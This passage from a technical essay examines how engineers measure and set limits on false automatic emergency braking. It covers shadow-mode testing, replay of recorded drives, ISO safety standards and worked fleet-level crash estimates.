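But driving safely *past* an object is a weaker test than driving through the position the radar recorded for it. If a lorry breaks down in the right-hand lane and ten drivers steer round it, all ten have passed it safely. Tesla's description contains no rule to keep that lorry off the whitelist, though the company may have had one. Counting only cars whose path crossed the object's recorded position would be a simple safeguard. Even when the whitelist is right about the sign, a lorry may later stop beneath it, and the system will ignore the lorry unless it can distinguish the lorry's reflection from the sign's.

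The 99.99% figure is a target for precision. If the system's confidence were accurate, about one in 10,000 full-strength braking events at that threshold would be false. Converting this to a rate per kilometre requires knowing how often the system reaches that confidence. Tesla gave no figure for how many passes were enough or how rare false braking had to be. Its statement that a car should almost always brake correctly, even for a UFO landing on the motorway in zero visibility, was a prediction, not a test result.

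Tesla later moved away from radar. By September 2022 it used only cameras, according to a sensor-performance specialist at a large carmaker interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2023). Tesla may have dropped radar for other reasons, such as cost, so the change does not show that the whitelist failed. The 2016 plan also includes no false-braking rate by which to judge the whitelist.

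### A virtual car beside the real one

A single silent brake command is easy to log, but it is harder to test what the system would do next, because after braking it would no longer be where the real car is. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt addressed this with a method called Virtual Assessment of Automation in Field Operation (VAAFO). In the thesis *How Stochastic can Help to Introduce Automated Driving*, Wachenfeld (2017) included VAAFO among ways of collecting data for safety assessment, after concluding that carmakers could not afford to prove safety statistically by test driving before automated cars were in mass use. Wang (2021) developed and implemented the method in the thesis *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation*.

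In VAAFO, the candidate software drives a virtual vehicle through a virtual copy of the surroundings, which the real car's sensors keep up to date, while a human or an older automated system drives the real car. The candidate software and the real car's driver make their decisions independently.

Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 100 km/h when the virtual one brakes at 4 metres per second squared for one second and then holds its new speed. It is now 4 metres per second slower than the real car. Three seconds after the braking began, it is 10 metres behind, having lost 2 metres during the braking and 8 in the next two seconds. If the real radar measures a van 40 metres ahead, the van is 50 metres ahead of the virtual vehicle. Without that correction, the candidate software would react to the 40-metre gap instead of the 50-metre one. Wang used a coordinate transformation to map objects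 detected by the real sensors into the virtual vehicle's surroundings.

The transformation cannot show what would be visible from a place without sensors. For example, a parked lorry may hide from the real car a child who would have been visible from 10 metres further back. Other drivers also respond to the real car, not the virtual one, so the virtual scene becomes less realistic as the two cars move apart. Wang therefore introduced a lifetime, which limits how long a virtual vehicle runs, and a birth cycle, which sets how often a new one starts. A short lifetime keeps the surroundings realistic but may end the test before the consequences of a decision appear. For recorded drives, *A Needle in a Haystack* (Weber, Thiem and Konigorski, 2021) proposed replacing the recorded traffic with simulated road users once the tested vehicle departs significantly from what the human did.

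VAAFO also changes what the car saves, because Wang and colleagues defined its triggers using a criticality index, a measure of how dangerous a situation is. This makes the method less dependent on the driver being right, since the virtual vehicle can get into danger that the real driver avoided. However, such a trigger may be a poor choice for detecting false braking. A virtual vehicle that brakes unnecessarily on an empty road is in no danger, so the index could stay low and the recorder might never save the event. A study using VAAFO to count false alarms could address this by also triggering on every brake command.

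Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method on two simulated cases and one real-world case. They found that it could assess safety during the drive and that the triggers could pick out critical situations, including unsafe ones nobody had anticipated. Three cases are enough to show that the method works but far too few to measure how often it misses a critical situation, and they provide no false-activation rate.

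Silent testing can be applied to a single component of a driving system. On a project page, *Verification and validation*, Wang also describes using it on software that detects lane markings, as part of a German research project. The driver's behaviour is a poor reference for such software because people can stay in their lane when the paint has worn away, so the reviewer has to know where the markings really were.

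### How common the practice is

Interviews with engineers show that the idea is familiar, but not how many companies use it. In 2022, Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 practitioners at seven companies in Sweden, and their paper attributes descriptions of silent running to two of the practitioners. A safety engineer at a large carmaker described a "shadowing function" that takes in all the sensor data and reacts in the background without controlling the car. A business developer at a small consultancy described something similar and proposed comparing the silent function's decisions with those of the active system. That comparison would show what a software update changes, but it would not reveal an error that both versions make, such as mistaking the sign for an obstacle.

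The other eleven may also use shadow mode. The questions were about finding critical test scenarios, so people had no particular reason to bring it up. The sensor specialist who mentioned Tesla described a different way to look for false alarms in AEB. That company collects a representative set of recordings covering hundreds of thousands of kilometres, defines a hazardous event such as false full braking, and searches the data for everything that triggers it. The engineers then use those situations to test the system and make a repeat less likely.

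The more recent interviews by Song, Gao and colleagues cover nine companies in six countries. Nearly all interviewees described combining simulation with real software, hardware and vehicles. One described continuously feeding vehicle logs back into testing as a future development, which suggests that at least some large companies do not yet do it routinely. Both studies recruited many participants through existing contacts and asked mainly about automated driving, so neither can be used to estimate the percentage of carmakers that test AEB silently.

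### Measuring errors and collecting training data

Many engineers use "shadow mode" to mean a way of finding useful training data, not a way of measuring anything. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes it as one of several filters a car uses to select recordings worth uploading, and credits Tesla with first proposing this explicitly for mass-produced cars. Other filters search for particular content, look for unusual speeds or turns, or flag anything that differs from normal driving. The company's servers then search and label the selected data, train a new model and test it in simulation.

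*Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes shadow mode as a training method in which the model learns partly from human drivers' decisions. The training can happen on central servers or in the cars themselves through federated learning, in which cars share model updates but not their raw recordings.

Engineers want a collection full of strange events for training, but it can be badly misleading for measurement. Suppose a fleet drives a million kilometres and the silent system issues 100 brake commands, of which 40 were required and 60 were false. The drivers also braked in 35 of the required cases and, for unrelated reasons, in 15 of the false ones. If the cars upload only disagreements, the engineers receive 5 required activations and 45 false ones. These data understate both the system's precision (10% instead of 40%), which makes it look worse, and its false-activation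 rate (45 per million kilometres instead of 60), which makes it look better.

The remedy requires little extra data. Each car can keep a short record of every command and upload full clips for a random sample of the agreements. In this example, a random fifth of the 50 agreements would be 10 clips, about 3 of them false. Multiplying by five gives an estimate of 15 false activations among the agreements, which brings the total back to 60. Estimates from real samples would vary around that number, but they would not be consistently too high or too low.

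Engineers also can't use the same drives to fix the software and then to grade it. If Tesla whitelisted a sign because ten cars had passed it safely, replaying those ten drives would produce no false braking at that sign, but it wouldn't test signs the fleet had not yet reached. Similarly, a model that learns from drivers' decisions will come to agree with drivers more often, including when they are inattentive or wrong. A fair measurement requires new drives with one fixed version of the software, and labels that don't depend only on what the driver did.

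## Replaying recorded drives and the limits of a silent system

Shadow mode tests only the software version installed in the car during the drive. After each change to the code, the cars would have to drive the whole distance again, and they would meet different traffic. Engineers avoid this by storing the camera, radar and speed data from a drive and feeding them into later versions on a computer. The old and new versions then process the same data, so a difference in their brake commands should come from the code. Bach, Holzäpfel and colleagues (2017), in *Reactive-Replay Approach for Verification and Validation of Closed-Loop Control Systems*, reused recorded drives to assess successive versions of a predictive cruise control, and reported that this substantially reduced test driving early in development.

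One recording can test many versions only if it includes ordinary driving. If the cars save only the clips in which version 1 commanded braking, replaying them through version 2 shows which of the old false activations are gone. It can't show new ones, because the cars saved no clips of places where only version 2 would brake. Weber and colleagues raise the same problem about scenarios collected by a silent system, which they expect to be valid only for the system running at the time. A carmaker therefore needs complete drives as well as clips, although complete drives take far more storage.

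### One braking event, replayed two ways

*Towards learning-based planning*, the 2024 paper on the nuPlan benchmark for driving software, distinguishes open-loop replay, in which the car moves as it did on the road whatever the software commands, from closed-loop simulation, in which the commands take effect and the car can depart from the recording.

The van in the earlier example is about to turn into a driveway. It is travelling at 10 metres per second and the car behind it at 20. The car's driver, who has seen the van's indicator, does not brake. The TTC thresholds are again 1.6 and 0.6 seconds. We assume that partial braking decelerates the car at 4 metres per second squared and that the van leaves the lane just after one second.

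| Time after the first command | Open-loop replay | Closed-loop simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gap 16 m, TTC 1.6 s, partial braking | Gap 16 m, TTC 1.6 s, partial braking |
| 0.5 s | Gap 11 m, TTC 1.1 s, partial braking | Gap 11.5 m, TTC 1.4 s, partial braking |
| 1.0 s | Gap 6 m, TTC 0.6 s, full braking | Gap 8 m, TTC 1.3 s, partial braking |

Both methods find the false activation, but open-loop replay makes it look worse than it would have been. The software escalates to full braking only because its earlier command had no effect. The first command of an event in an open-loop log is therefore much more reliable than anything after it.

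Closed-loop simulation also quantifies the harm. After one second of braking, the car has lost 4 metres per second, or about 14 km/h. But the simulation also requires a prediction of what everyone else would have done. Suppose a second car was following 20 metres behind at the same speed. If the simulation repeats that car's recorded motion and the first car holds its lower speed, the second car hits it 5.5 seconds after the braking began. Almost any real driver would have slowed down by then.

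### What the braking would have caused

The brakes never act in shadow mode, so nobody observes what they would have caused. Replay inherits this gap.

The clearest example is the car behind the tested car, which cannot brake in a replay. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, ran four driving models through scenes reconstructed from real recordings, once with the other vehicles repeating their recorded motion and once with those vehicles able to brake. Across 656 pairs of runs, collisions that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 to 9 when the traffic could react. Of the 195, 98% were rear-end collisions, and only 6% came after the tested car had braked harder than 4 metres per second squared. Even gentle slowing could cause a crash that a real driver behind would probably have avoided.

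False braking can endanger the car behind, but whether a simulation shows a collision can depend on the braking limit an engineer chose for that car. *OnCue* (2026), a study of simulated driving hazards, used followers that could brake at up to 3.4 metres per second squared. In 10 of the 13 rear contacts in one set of runs, the tested car had slowed more sharply than that, as automatic emergency braking also can. Suppose a false activation brakes at 8 metres per second squared for one second, and a driver following 12 metres behind at the same speed takes that second to react. The gap is then 8 metres and the closing speed 8 metres per second, so the follower must brake at 4 metres per second squared to avoid a crash. A simulated follower limited to 3.4 would crash, while one allowed 5 would not.

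Drivers also don't adapt to a silent system, so silent testing can't measure how they would respond to a live one. A driver who feels a false activation may press the accelerator to override it, which shortens the braking, or may switch automatic emergency braking off for good. Over months, some drivers may also come to rely on the system and watch the road less.

Alert drivers also prevent many of the events in which AEB would have been right to brake. AEB activates only in the last second or two before a collision, and most drivers brake before then, so TTC never reaches the threshold and the log contains no correct activation. Drivers don't generally brake early for overhead signs, so false activations caused by those signs remain in the log.

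Suppose a fleet meets 100 situations in which the car would hit something if the driver did nothing, and 10 harmless objects that make the software brake. If professional test drivers brake early in 95 of the 100 situations, that leaves 5 correct activations and 10 false ones, a precision of 33%. If ordinary customers brake early in only 80, the same software makes 20 correct activations and the same 10 false ones, a precision of 67%.

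The 33% is a fair figure for the professional drivers, who would brake just as early with the system switched on, but it is too low for the customers. It also doesn't measure how well the software recognises an emergency when the driver isn't braking, which is the situation AEB is meant for. The false-activation rate per kilometre transfers better from one group to the other, though not perfectly, because drivers who pass cyclists closely will also set off more false activations.

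### Why emergency braking suffers less than Level 2

For AEB, a recorded drive mostly lacks what would have happened after the brake command. A live system does not change the traffic until it acts, so the recording up to that moment is a good record of what the system would have met. In the earlier example of a fleet with 14 false activations in 10 million kilometres, even if each one disturbed the next ten seconds of traffic, the recording would be wrong for 140 seconds out of 720 million.

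The collision warning is an exception. On a live system, a distracted driver who hears it may brake in time, so automatic emergency braking never has to. The warning does little to prevent false braking for an overhead sign, because the driver looks up, finds nothing wrong and carries on. A silent test without warnings may therefore record more correct activations than the live system would, and overstate its precision. Alert test drivers have the opposite effect, and we can't tell from the silent data alone which effect is larger.

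A Level 2 system acts continuously, so its own driving would have led to situations different from those recorded. If it travelled half a metre per second slower than the human did, it would be 30 metres behind after a minute. Another car may have merged into that space, or the traffic lights may have changed. The recorded radar data then describe a gap the system would never have faced.

Steering adds another problem, because the cameras recorded the road from only one path. Li and colleagues generated new images for other positions and checked how well the driving models detected objects in them. They treated the images as reliable up to 3 metres to the side for one model and 2 metres for another, and up to a 10-degree difference in heading. Across all runs, 22% of the simulated steps fell outside the limits they used. AEB brakes without steering, so the car stays on the path the cameras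 recorded, although the traffic around it will have moved.

Open-loop replay can also hide a Level 2 system's faults. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested a driving model trained on human driving and found that it had wrongly learned to take other cars' movements as a cue for its own. The fault showed up only when the simulated traffic reacted to the model. In a recording, the surrounding cars move as they did around the human driver, so such a model can get useful cues from them.

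This matters for phantom braking because the Tesla slowdowns that the US regulator investigated happened with at least cruise control engaged. Replaying recordings of human driving might reproduce a slowdown caused by a fixed object beside the road, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often phantom braking happens at speeds and distances set by the system.

### When the driver disagrees

Engineers still have to interpret the cases in which the system commanded braking and the driver did not brake. Sometimes the driver knew more than the system, for example from seeing brake lights further ahead through the windows of the car in front, or from exchanging a glance with a waiting pedestrian. If the sensors did not capture that information, replay cannot recover it, and the activation may look reasonable to a reviewer who has only the sensor data.

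The recording can help show when a driver braked late. Suppose a car approaches a stationary van at 10 metres per second, and the system commands braking when the van is 16 metres away. Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of a little over 3 metres per second squared. A driver who starts braking 0.8 seconds later has 8 metres left and needs more than 6 metres per second squared. Hard braking for the same object soon after the command is therefore evidence that the system was right and the driver was slow.

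The driver may also be wrong and avoid a collision only because someone else moved. If a cyclist swerves onto the pavement to avoid the car, the car's data show a driver who held a steady speed and hit nothing. A count that uses the driver's behaviour as the reference would record the system's activation as false.

Comparing whole paths instead of brake commands can produce the opposite error. Weber and colleagues describe a case in which the silent system chooses a different path from the human driver, and another road user, repeating its recorded motion, hits the virtual car. The system looks dangerous only because the other road user could not respond to it. Someone has to find and remove such cases by hand.

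### Filling in the missing outcome

The hypothetical-path rule described earlier is one way to estimate what would have happened if the driver had not braked. It assumes that the other road user would have moved in the same way regardless. Betschinske and Peters defend this assumption by pointing out that the prediction covers at most five seconds and concerns objects ahead. The assumption is reasonable for a van whose driver is looking the other way, but less so for a pedestrian, because people often step into the road only once they see a car slowing. If the car had kept its speed, the pedestrian might have waited, and the rule would then count a false activation as a correct one.

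In Li Auto's simulation, described in *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, the car follows the recording until the software commands braking. A model of the car's brakes, based on driving data, then determines how it slows. Other road users keep their recorded motion. This method is suited to testing whether braking would have prevented a recorded crash and how much speed the car would have lost in a false activation. It cannot measure the risk of being hit from behind, and the company's simulator scores for false braking are based only on lost speed.

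To estimate that risk, the other vehicles have to react to the tested car, and the estimate depends on how they react. The nuPlan benchmark uses a formula that makes a vehicle slow for whatever is in front of it, but its pedestrians and cyclists do not react because their behaviour is hard to model. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compares several simulators in a case where the tested car joins a main road earlier than it did in the recording. In one simulator, the car behind braked too weakly. In another, it largely kept to its recorded motion and crashed, and in a third it slowed in time. In *Apollo World* (2026), the tested car's collision rate in busy scenes was 3.8% with the default traffic, 2.1% with the most cautious traffic and 15.6% with the most aggressive.

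Errors from replayed traffic have no simple correction either. In *Apollo World*, letting vehicles react raised the share of ordinary test runs without a collision from 92.32% to 98.94%. In *REINS* (2026), which tested path-planning software on German motorway recordings, letting vehicles react instead raised the collision rate, from 6.12% to 6.94% for the paper's own planner and from 12.78% to 15.36% for the strongest rival. *SinD 2.0* (2026) also reports that intersection tests became much harder once other road users could react. These studies concern software that drives continuously, so their percentages do not transfer to AEB, but they suggest that an engineer can't predict even the direction of the error.

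None of these methods finds a missed activation in a drive that nobody looked at. To find those, engineers have to sample periods in which the system commanded nothing. Random sampling is unbiased but inefficient. If the system misses one emergency per million kilometres and the fleet averages 50 km/h, it misses one per 20,000 hours of driving. A reviewer who watches 1,000 random hours has about a 5% chance of finding one.

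Choosing periods when the driver braked hard is quicker, but many of them contain no miss. A driver who brakes at a TTC of three seconds acts well before AEB is due to, so the system's silence does not show that it missed anything. To learn whether AEB would have acted in time, engineers would have to simulate the car driving on, which requires sensor data from positions closer to the hazard than the car was at that moment. The reviewer also needs a source of information other than the system's own list of objects, because a pedestrian the software failed to detect will be missing from that list during replay too.

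### Failures that come from the recording

Replay can also go wrong because the recording is bad. Applied Intuition, which sells software for this work, gives an example in *How Quality Metrics Reduced AEB Resimulation Failures from 73% to 3%*, a 2026 article by Helmich, Rand and Tamke. The failures in the title are replay jobs that crashed, not wrong brake commands. Some recordings had no speed signal for tens of minutes while the cameras and radar ran normally. Others contained empty stretches from when the car was starting up or parked, or lacked a required type of data altogether. An empty stretch could pass the usual check for gaps because it contained no messages, so the longest gap between messages was calculated as zero.

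The remedy was to divide the recordings into 30-second segments and replay only those that contained all four required data types, with no gap longer than one second. This is a vendor's account of one batch, and the failure rate was bound to fall once the company stopped submitting unusable data. The one-second limit is also lenient for AEB. In the van example, the entire false activation lasted about one second, so a permitted gap could hide it. Engineers who discard segments also need to subtract their distance from the total driven. If they discard a quarter of the kilometres but still divide by the full distance, the false-activation rate will be a quarter too low.

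Smaller gaps in the recorded data may be worse than large ones because they don't crash the software and can go unnoticed. If one missing frame restarts the 0.3-second wait before the simple AEB system acts on a predicted collision, the brake command comes late or not at all. In *REINS*, deleting 5% of the frames from a simulated motorway test raised the planner's collision rate from 5.67% to 6.88%, and raised the rate for the best competing method from 12.83% to 16.50%.

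The recorder and the software it is recording may also lose different data. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *ros2probe*, studied this in ROS 2, a framework widely used for robots and experimental automated cars. A standard recorder is sent its own copy of every message, and its losses are unrelated to those of the running software. A replay may therefore include an object position that the software never received on the road. When the network was nearly full, the extra copies caused further losses, and the software being recorded missed 38.5% of its messages.

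Even a perfect recording can give different results each time it is replayed. In *RSLCPP*, Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues (2026) replayed a public recording 100 times on each of several processors, using a program that works out a vehicle's position from laser scans. Every run gave the same result on one desktop processor, but results varied between runs on two server processors because the timing of the computations affects the order in which parts of the program run. Once the researchers made that order constant, every run on every processor gave the same result.

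Production cars may vary less than these research systems. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (2026) explains that AUTOSAR, a standard for automotive software, has a rule that makes each component read its inputs and write its outputs at set moments, however long the computation takes. But a replay can be repeatable and still not match what happens in the car. If the software takes a tenth of a second longer in the car than on the test computer, every replay will have the same timing error unless engineers add the delay back.

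Engineers can check for all of these faults at once by replaying the recorded drives through the version that ran silently in the car and comparing its commands with those it logged on the road. Suppose it issued 100 commands on the road, and the replay reproduces 90 of them and adds 5 new ones. A later version that issues 95 commands in replay may be no better, because the original version also issues 95 in replay.

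## How rare false braking must be

Shadow mode and replay can give a false-activation rate, but engineers also need a limit to compare it with. They should set the limit before measuring, because a team that already knows its system brakes falsely once every 300,000 kilometres will be tempted to decide that this is good enough. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) describe how to assess the risk, but neither sets a permitted rate of false braking.

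### Faults and misjudgements

ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a damaged circuit or a programming error that makes the car brake when its design doesn't call for it. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448, concerns systems that work as designed but misjudge the scene, such as AEB that brakes for an overhead sign. The current edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian AEB system, makes the same distinction.

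Which standard applies to false braking can depend on a single design decision. A carmaker may cap the strength of AEB so that false braking does less harm. The preliminary version of ISO 21448 (ISO, 2019) includes such a cap in the intended behaviour. Braking for a sign, up to the cap, therefore falls under ISO 21448, while a fault that lets the brakes exceed the cap falls under ISO 26262.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard on three scales, which *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) also recommends for SOTIF:

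- **Severity (S0 to S3):** how badly the hazard could injure someone.
- **Exposure (E0 to E4):** how likely the car is to be in a situation where the hazard could do harm.
- **Controllability (C0 to C3):** how well the people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, with C3 the hardest to control. These people include the driver behind.

The ratings together determine how strict the development process has to be. They do not produce a permitted number of false alarms per kilometre.

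ISO 21448 uses a simpler version of the same ideas. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) explains that in the first step engineers decide only whether severity and controllability are zero, and leave out exposure. Neither is zero for false braking on a motorway, because the car behind may be unable to stop and its driver may be hurt. The carmaker then needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk is reasonable, and a validation target, a value used to argue that the criterion is met. The criterion could be no more than one induced crash per 200 million kilometres, and the target could be a certain distance of test driving without a false activation.

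Putze and colleagues object that a hazard rated "controllable in general" can still occasionally injure someone, and that ISO 21448 gives no reason why a yes-or-no rating is enough. They also found that the standard's main clauses do not require anyone to quantify risk, so a carmaker can follow it without setting a maximum false-activation rate.

### From a false alarm to a crash

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a system brakes hard without need once per million kilometres. Another car is following closely in 10% of those cases, and its driver fails to react in time in 5% of the cases with a close follower. One false activation in 200 therefore causes a crash, or one crash per 200 million kilometres.

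Even one false braking per million kilometres would cause about 37 crashes a year in a fleet of 500,000 cars. If each car covers 15,000 kilometres a year, the fleet drives 7.5 billion kilometres and brakes falsely 7,500 times, 750 of them with a car close behind.

ISO 21448 contains a general version of this calculation in an annex, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, set out as a product:

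*rate of harm = rate of false braking × P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe enough)*

Each probability is conditional on the previous step having happened. In the hypothetical fleet, the first two probabilities are 10% and 5%, and the last is 100% because every crash counts as harm. Dividing the permitted rate of harm by the product of the three probabilities gives the permitted rate of false braking.

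Putze and colleagues raise two objections to the formula that matter for AEB. First, the probabilities depend on the system. If most of its false activations happen in dense city traffic, a car will be close behind far more often than 10% of the time, so a carmaker can't take the 10% from general traffic data. Second, several kinds of behaviour can lead to the same harm. Sudden slowdowns under cruise control also cause rear-end crashes, so a limit on induced crashes has to cover both functions together. If AEB and cruise control each use up the whole limit, the car induces twice as many crashes as allowed.

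### Borrowing a limit from accident statistics

ISO's 2019 document works through a derivation for AEB. Its principle is that AEB must not expose people to a higher risk of a rear-end crash than they already accept in cars without it. The steps are as follows:

1. Divide the distance that all cars drive in a year by the number of rear-end crashes, separately for each speed limit. This gives the average distance between crashes.
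2. Multiply by a safety factor, so that errors in the statistics do not make the target too lenient.
3. Simulate false braking with a second car following at the same speed. Draw its distance and its driver's reaction time at random from known distributions, and record the share of runs that end in a crash.
4. Multiply the distance from step 2 by that share. The result is the distance the system should cover per false activation.

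Carmakers have to supply the statistics for their own market. A rough calculation for the United States, covering all speeds and with no safety factor, shows how lenient the method can be. Americans drive roughly 5 trillion kilometres a year and had 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, or one crash per 2.3 million kilometres. If one false activation in 200 causes a crash, as in the hypothetical fleet, the method would allow one false activation every 11,000 kilometres. A typical driver would then get an unnecessary emergency stop every nine months, which customers would not put up with.

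Betschinske and colleagues also describe a simpler version, which skips steps 3 and 4 and treats every false activation as a crash. This makes the limit 200 times stricter, at one per 2.3 million kilometres. The hypothetical system, with one false activation per million kilometres, would easily meet the original limit but not the stricter one. The estimate of how often the follower crashes therefore affects the result more than the accident statistics.

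A fleet average can also hide a driver who gets false braking every day. If one car brakes for the same overhead sign on each of 500 commutes a year, the rate for a fleet that drives 7.5 billion kilometres barely changes. ISO therefore adds a second condition, that in no situation may a particular vehicle systematically behave in an unacceptable way, such as when a structure always makes AEB brake too much. In the same document, ISO accepts a known weakness in which AEB reacts to a drinks can moving across the road, because drivers so rarely meet one.

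A system could also meet its target over a whole year and still be well over it on wet nights. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviewed earlier work on such targets and found none that examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

### Why the limit must include severity

In ISO's example, AEB can brake at up to 0.9 g, or about 9 metres per second squared, and cut the car's speed by up to 50 km/h. The safety goal is to avoid unneeded braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. Deceleration rises by 15 metres per second squared each second, so after 340 milliseconds the car has lost only about 3 km/h. If the braking continues, the car loses the full 50 km/h in just under two seconds. Each event would count as one false activation, though the shorter one may be barely noticeable.

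The table shows what happens to a car following 15 metres behind at 72 km/h if its driver does nothing and the car in front holds its lower speed after braking.

| False braking | Time until contact | Closing speed at contact |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² for 0.5 s | 7.8 s | 7 km/h |
| 4 m/s² for 1 s | 4.3 s | 14 km/h |
| 8 m/s² for 1 s | 2.4 s | 29 km/h |
| 8 m/s² for 2 s | 1.9 s | 56 km/h |

Almost any driver will notice within 7.8 seconds that the gap is closing. In the last row, even a driver who reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the car in front hits it at 14 km/h. Longer and harder braking makes a crash more likely and more severe, so the 5% in the hypothetical calculation isn't a constant.

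Few rear-end crashes are deadly. They are the most common type of collision among human drivers but account for only about 5% of deaths, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a report on the company's self-driving cars. The 2019 American figures work out at roughly one injury for every four rear-end crashes and one death for every 1,200. If the 37 induced crashes were typical, they would cause about ten injuries a year and one death about every 30 years. They may not be, since false braking at motorway speed would do more harm than in slow traffic.

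A carmaker can deal with this by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. *STEAM & MoSAFE* gives such limits as an example of a quantitative criterion. Engineers would estimate the severity of a crash from the sudden change in speed it causes. The carmaker could then allow brief, mild braking fairly often but require a 50 km/h loss of speed to be extremely rare.

The limits also have to reflect how each function brakes. Cellina, Donà and colleagues (2026), in *Will it stop?*, drove production cars towards a stationary target and found that AEB concentrated its braking in the last moments before impact, while adaptive cruise control slowed the car more progressively. They tested braking that was needed, but the same difference probably carries over to false activations. In the Tesla slowdowns described earlier, a car that lost 20 miles per hour over three seconds would give the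 follower in the table about 3.2 seconds before contact, while an AEB activation that cut speed by nearly as much in one second would leave 2.4 seconds.

ISO's example also proposes limiting the strength or duration of AEB braking, but the limit would apply in real emergencies too. If AEB starts 1.6 seconds before impact, the algebra given earlier shows that halving the braking from 8 to 4 metres per second squared halves the closing speed it can cancel, from 92 to 46 km/h.

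### Whether drivers can cope

ISO's AEB example assumes that the driver of the braking car cannot control the hazard. That depends partly on whether the driver can override the braking with the accelerator. *ADAS Automatic Emergency Brake System*, a page from the Bundeswehr University in Munich, describes a system that switches off the accelerator during emergency braking so that it does not work against the brakes. Drivers in the Tesla slowdowns cut false activations short by accelerating, which would not be possible with this design.

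The same page describes a second hazard. Hard braking throws the driver forward, which can push a foot resting on the accelerator further down. The car would then surge ahead as soon as the brakes released. After several trials, designers required drivers to move their foot from the accelerator to the brake and back before the car would pull away again.

In *Aktive Gefahrenbremsungen*, Fuchs, Abendroth and Bruder tested false braking on an airfield near Darmstadt for six carmakers and suppliers. Sixty car drivers and 30 truck drivers followed a dummy vehicle at 60 km/h, 20 to 25 metres behind. Each driver's nine laps included two justified activations, two false ones and one dangerous approach in which the system did nothing. The false activations were partial braking that then released, full braking that then released, or full braking to a standstill. Partial braking slowed the cars at 6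 m/s² and the trucks at 4 m/s², and full braking slowed them at 10 and 7 m/s².

The car drivers shifted their gaze about twice as often during a false activation as during a dangerous approach to the dummy. Truck drivers also looked around more, though the difference was smaller. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the drivers were looking for the reason for the braking and might miss something important ahead while doing so. Skin conductance, a measure of stress, did not differ significantly between false and justified braking, or between the three forms of false braking. This is weak evidence that the form makes no difference, because a test with 60 people could miss a moderate effect. Skin conductance also reflects only the stress of the driver whose vehicle brakes, which has little to do with whether the car behind can stop.

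ISO's derivation relies on a simulation of the driver behind. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (2020) also uses a model, to calculate the gap a human driver needs behind a car that brakes automatically. Waymo has records of real crashes. Its cars had 14 rear-end collisions, and in eight of them another driver hit a Waymo car that was stopped or slowing gradually for traffic. Six of the eight happened at contact speeds below 6 miles per hour. These crashes show that some followers fail to react even to gentle, ordinary slowing, though none involved false emergency braking. They can't confirm or refute the 5%, because nobody counted the times a follower did react.

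### Trust and the off switch

In the Darmstadt experiment, most drivers rated all three forms of false braking as annoying or very annoying. A rough calculation shows how much safety would be lost if this annoyance led drivers to switch AEB off.

Without AEB, the 500,000 hypothetical cars would run into the vehicle ahead about 3,300 times a year at the American rate. The PARTS estimate of a 49% reduction means that AEB prevents about 1,600 of those crashes, more than forty for each one that false braking causes. This ratio slightly understates AEB's benefit, because the 37 crashes caused by false braking include minor bumps that nobody would report to the police. If 2.3% of drivers switched AEB off, the fleet would have 37 more crashes a year, as many as false braking causes. At 7,500 false activations a year, it would take about 18 months for that many drivers to switch AEB off, if each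 activation happened to a different driver and made that driver switch it off for good.

Most drivers surely wouldn't react that strongly to one event, so 18 months is close to a worst case. *Cross-vehicle injury spillovers of ADAS functions* (Anowar, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that drivers do not always keep warning and assistance functions on. But they may switch them off for many reasons, including frequent warnings that never lead to braking. To set a limit on this basis, a carmaker would need to know how many drivers switch AEB off after one false activation, and how many after two.

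False alarms may also change how drivers behave with the system on. In one driving-simulator experiment, people had nine encounters with an AEB system that tended towards false alarms, one that tended towards misses, or one that worked perfectly. The system then failed to detect a pedestrian in the road. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better able to avoid the pedestrian than either of the other groups. Tolerating some misses in minor situations could therefore keep drivers watching the road, but it is risky because those misses would cause harm in a real fleet.

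The system missed the pedestrian, so the experiment does not show whether drivers ignore a *correct* warning after several false ones. That danger is greater for forward collision warning, which only works if the driver responds. AEB, as long as it is on, still brakes when the driver no longer trusts it.

### Net benefit or a ceiling on harm

Those who favour a net-benefit limit judge the system by the crashes it prevents minus the crashes it causes. Under ISO's 2019 document, a carmaker may release a system that increases one risk if it reduces others enough to compensate, provided that the overall risk is not significantly higher than with existing comparable systems. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the AEB example similarly, as requiring that the system not cause more rear-end crashes than it could prevent. They add that a limit based on all rear-end crashes by human drivers is too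 generous, because AEB can't prevent all of them.

Others would cap the harm the system causes, however many crashes it prevents. Betschinske and colleagues list an especially strict principle, "Effectively No Fleet Incidents". The table applies four possible limits to the hypothetical fleet. Where a limit depends on how often false activations lead to crashes, the table assumes that one in 200 does. The last row applies one literal reading of the strict principle over 15 years of driving.

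| Limit | Permitted rate of false hard braking |
|---|---|
| No more induced crashes than human drivers' rear-end crashes | One per 11,000 km |
| No more induced crashes than AEB prevents | One per 23,000 km |
| Every false activation counts as a crash, at the human rate | One per 2.3 million km |
| At most one induced crash in the life of the fleet | One per 560 million km |

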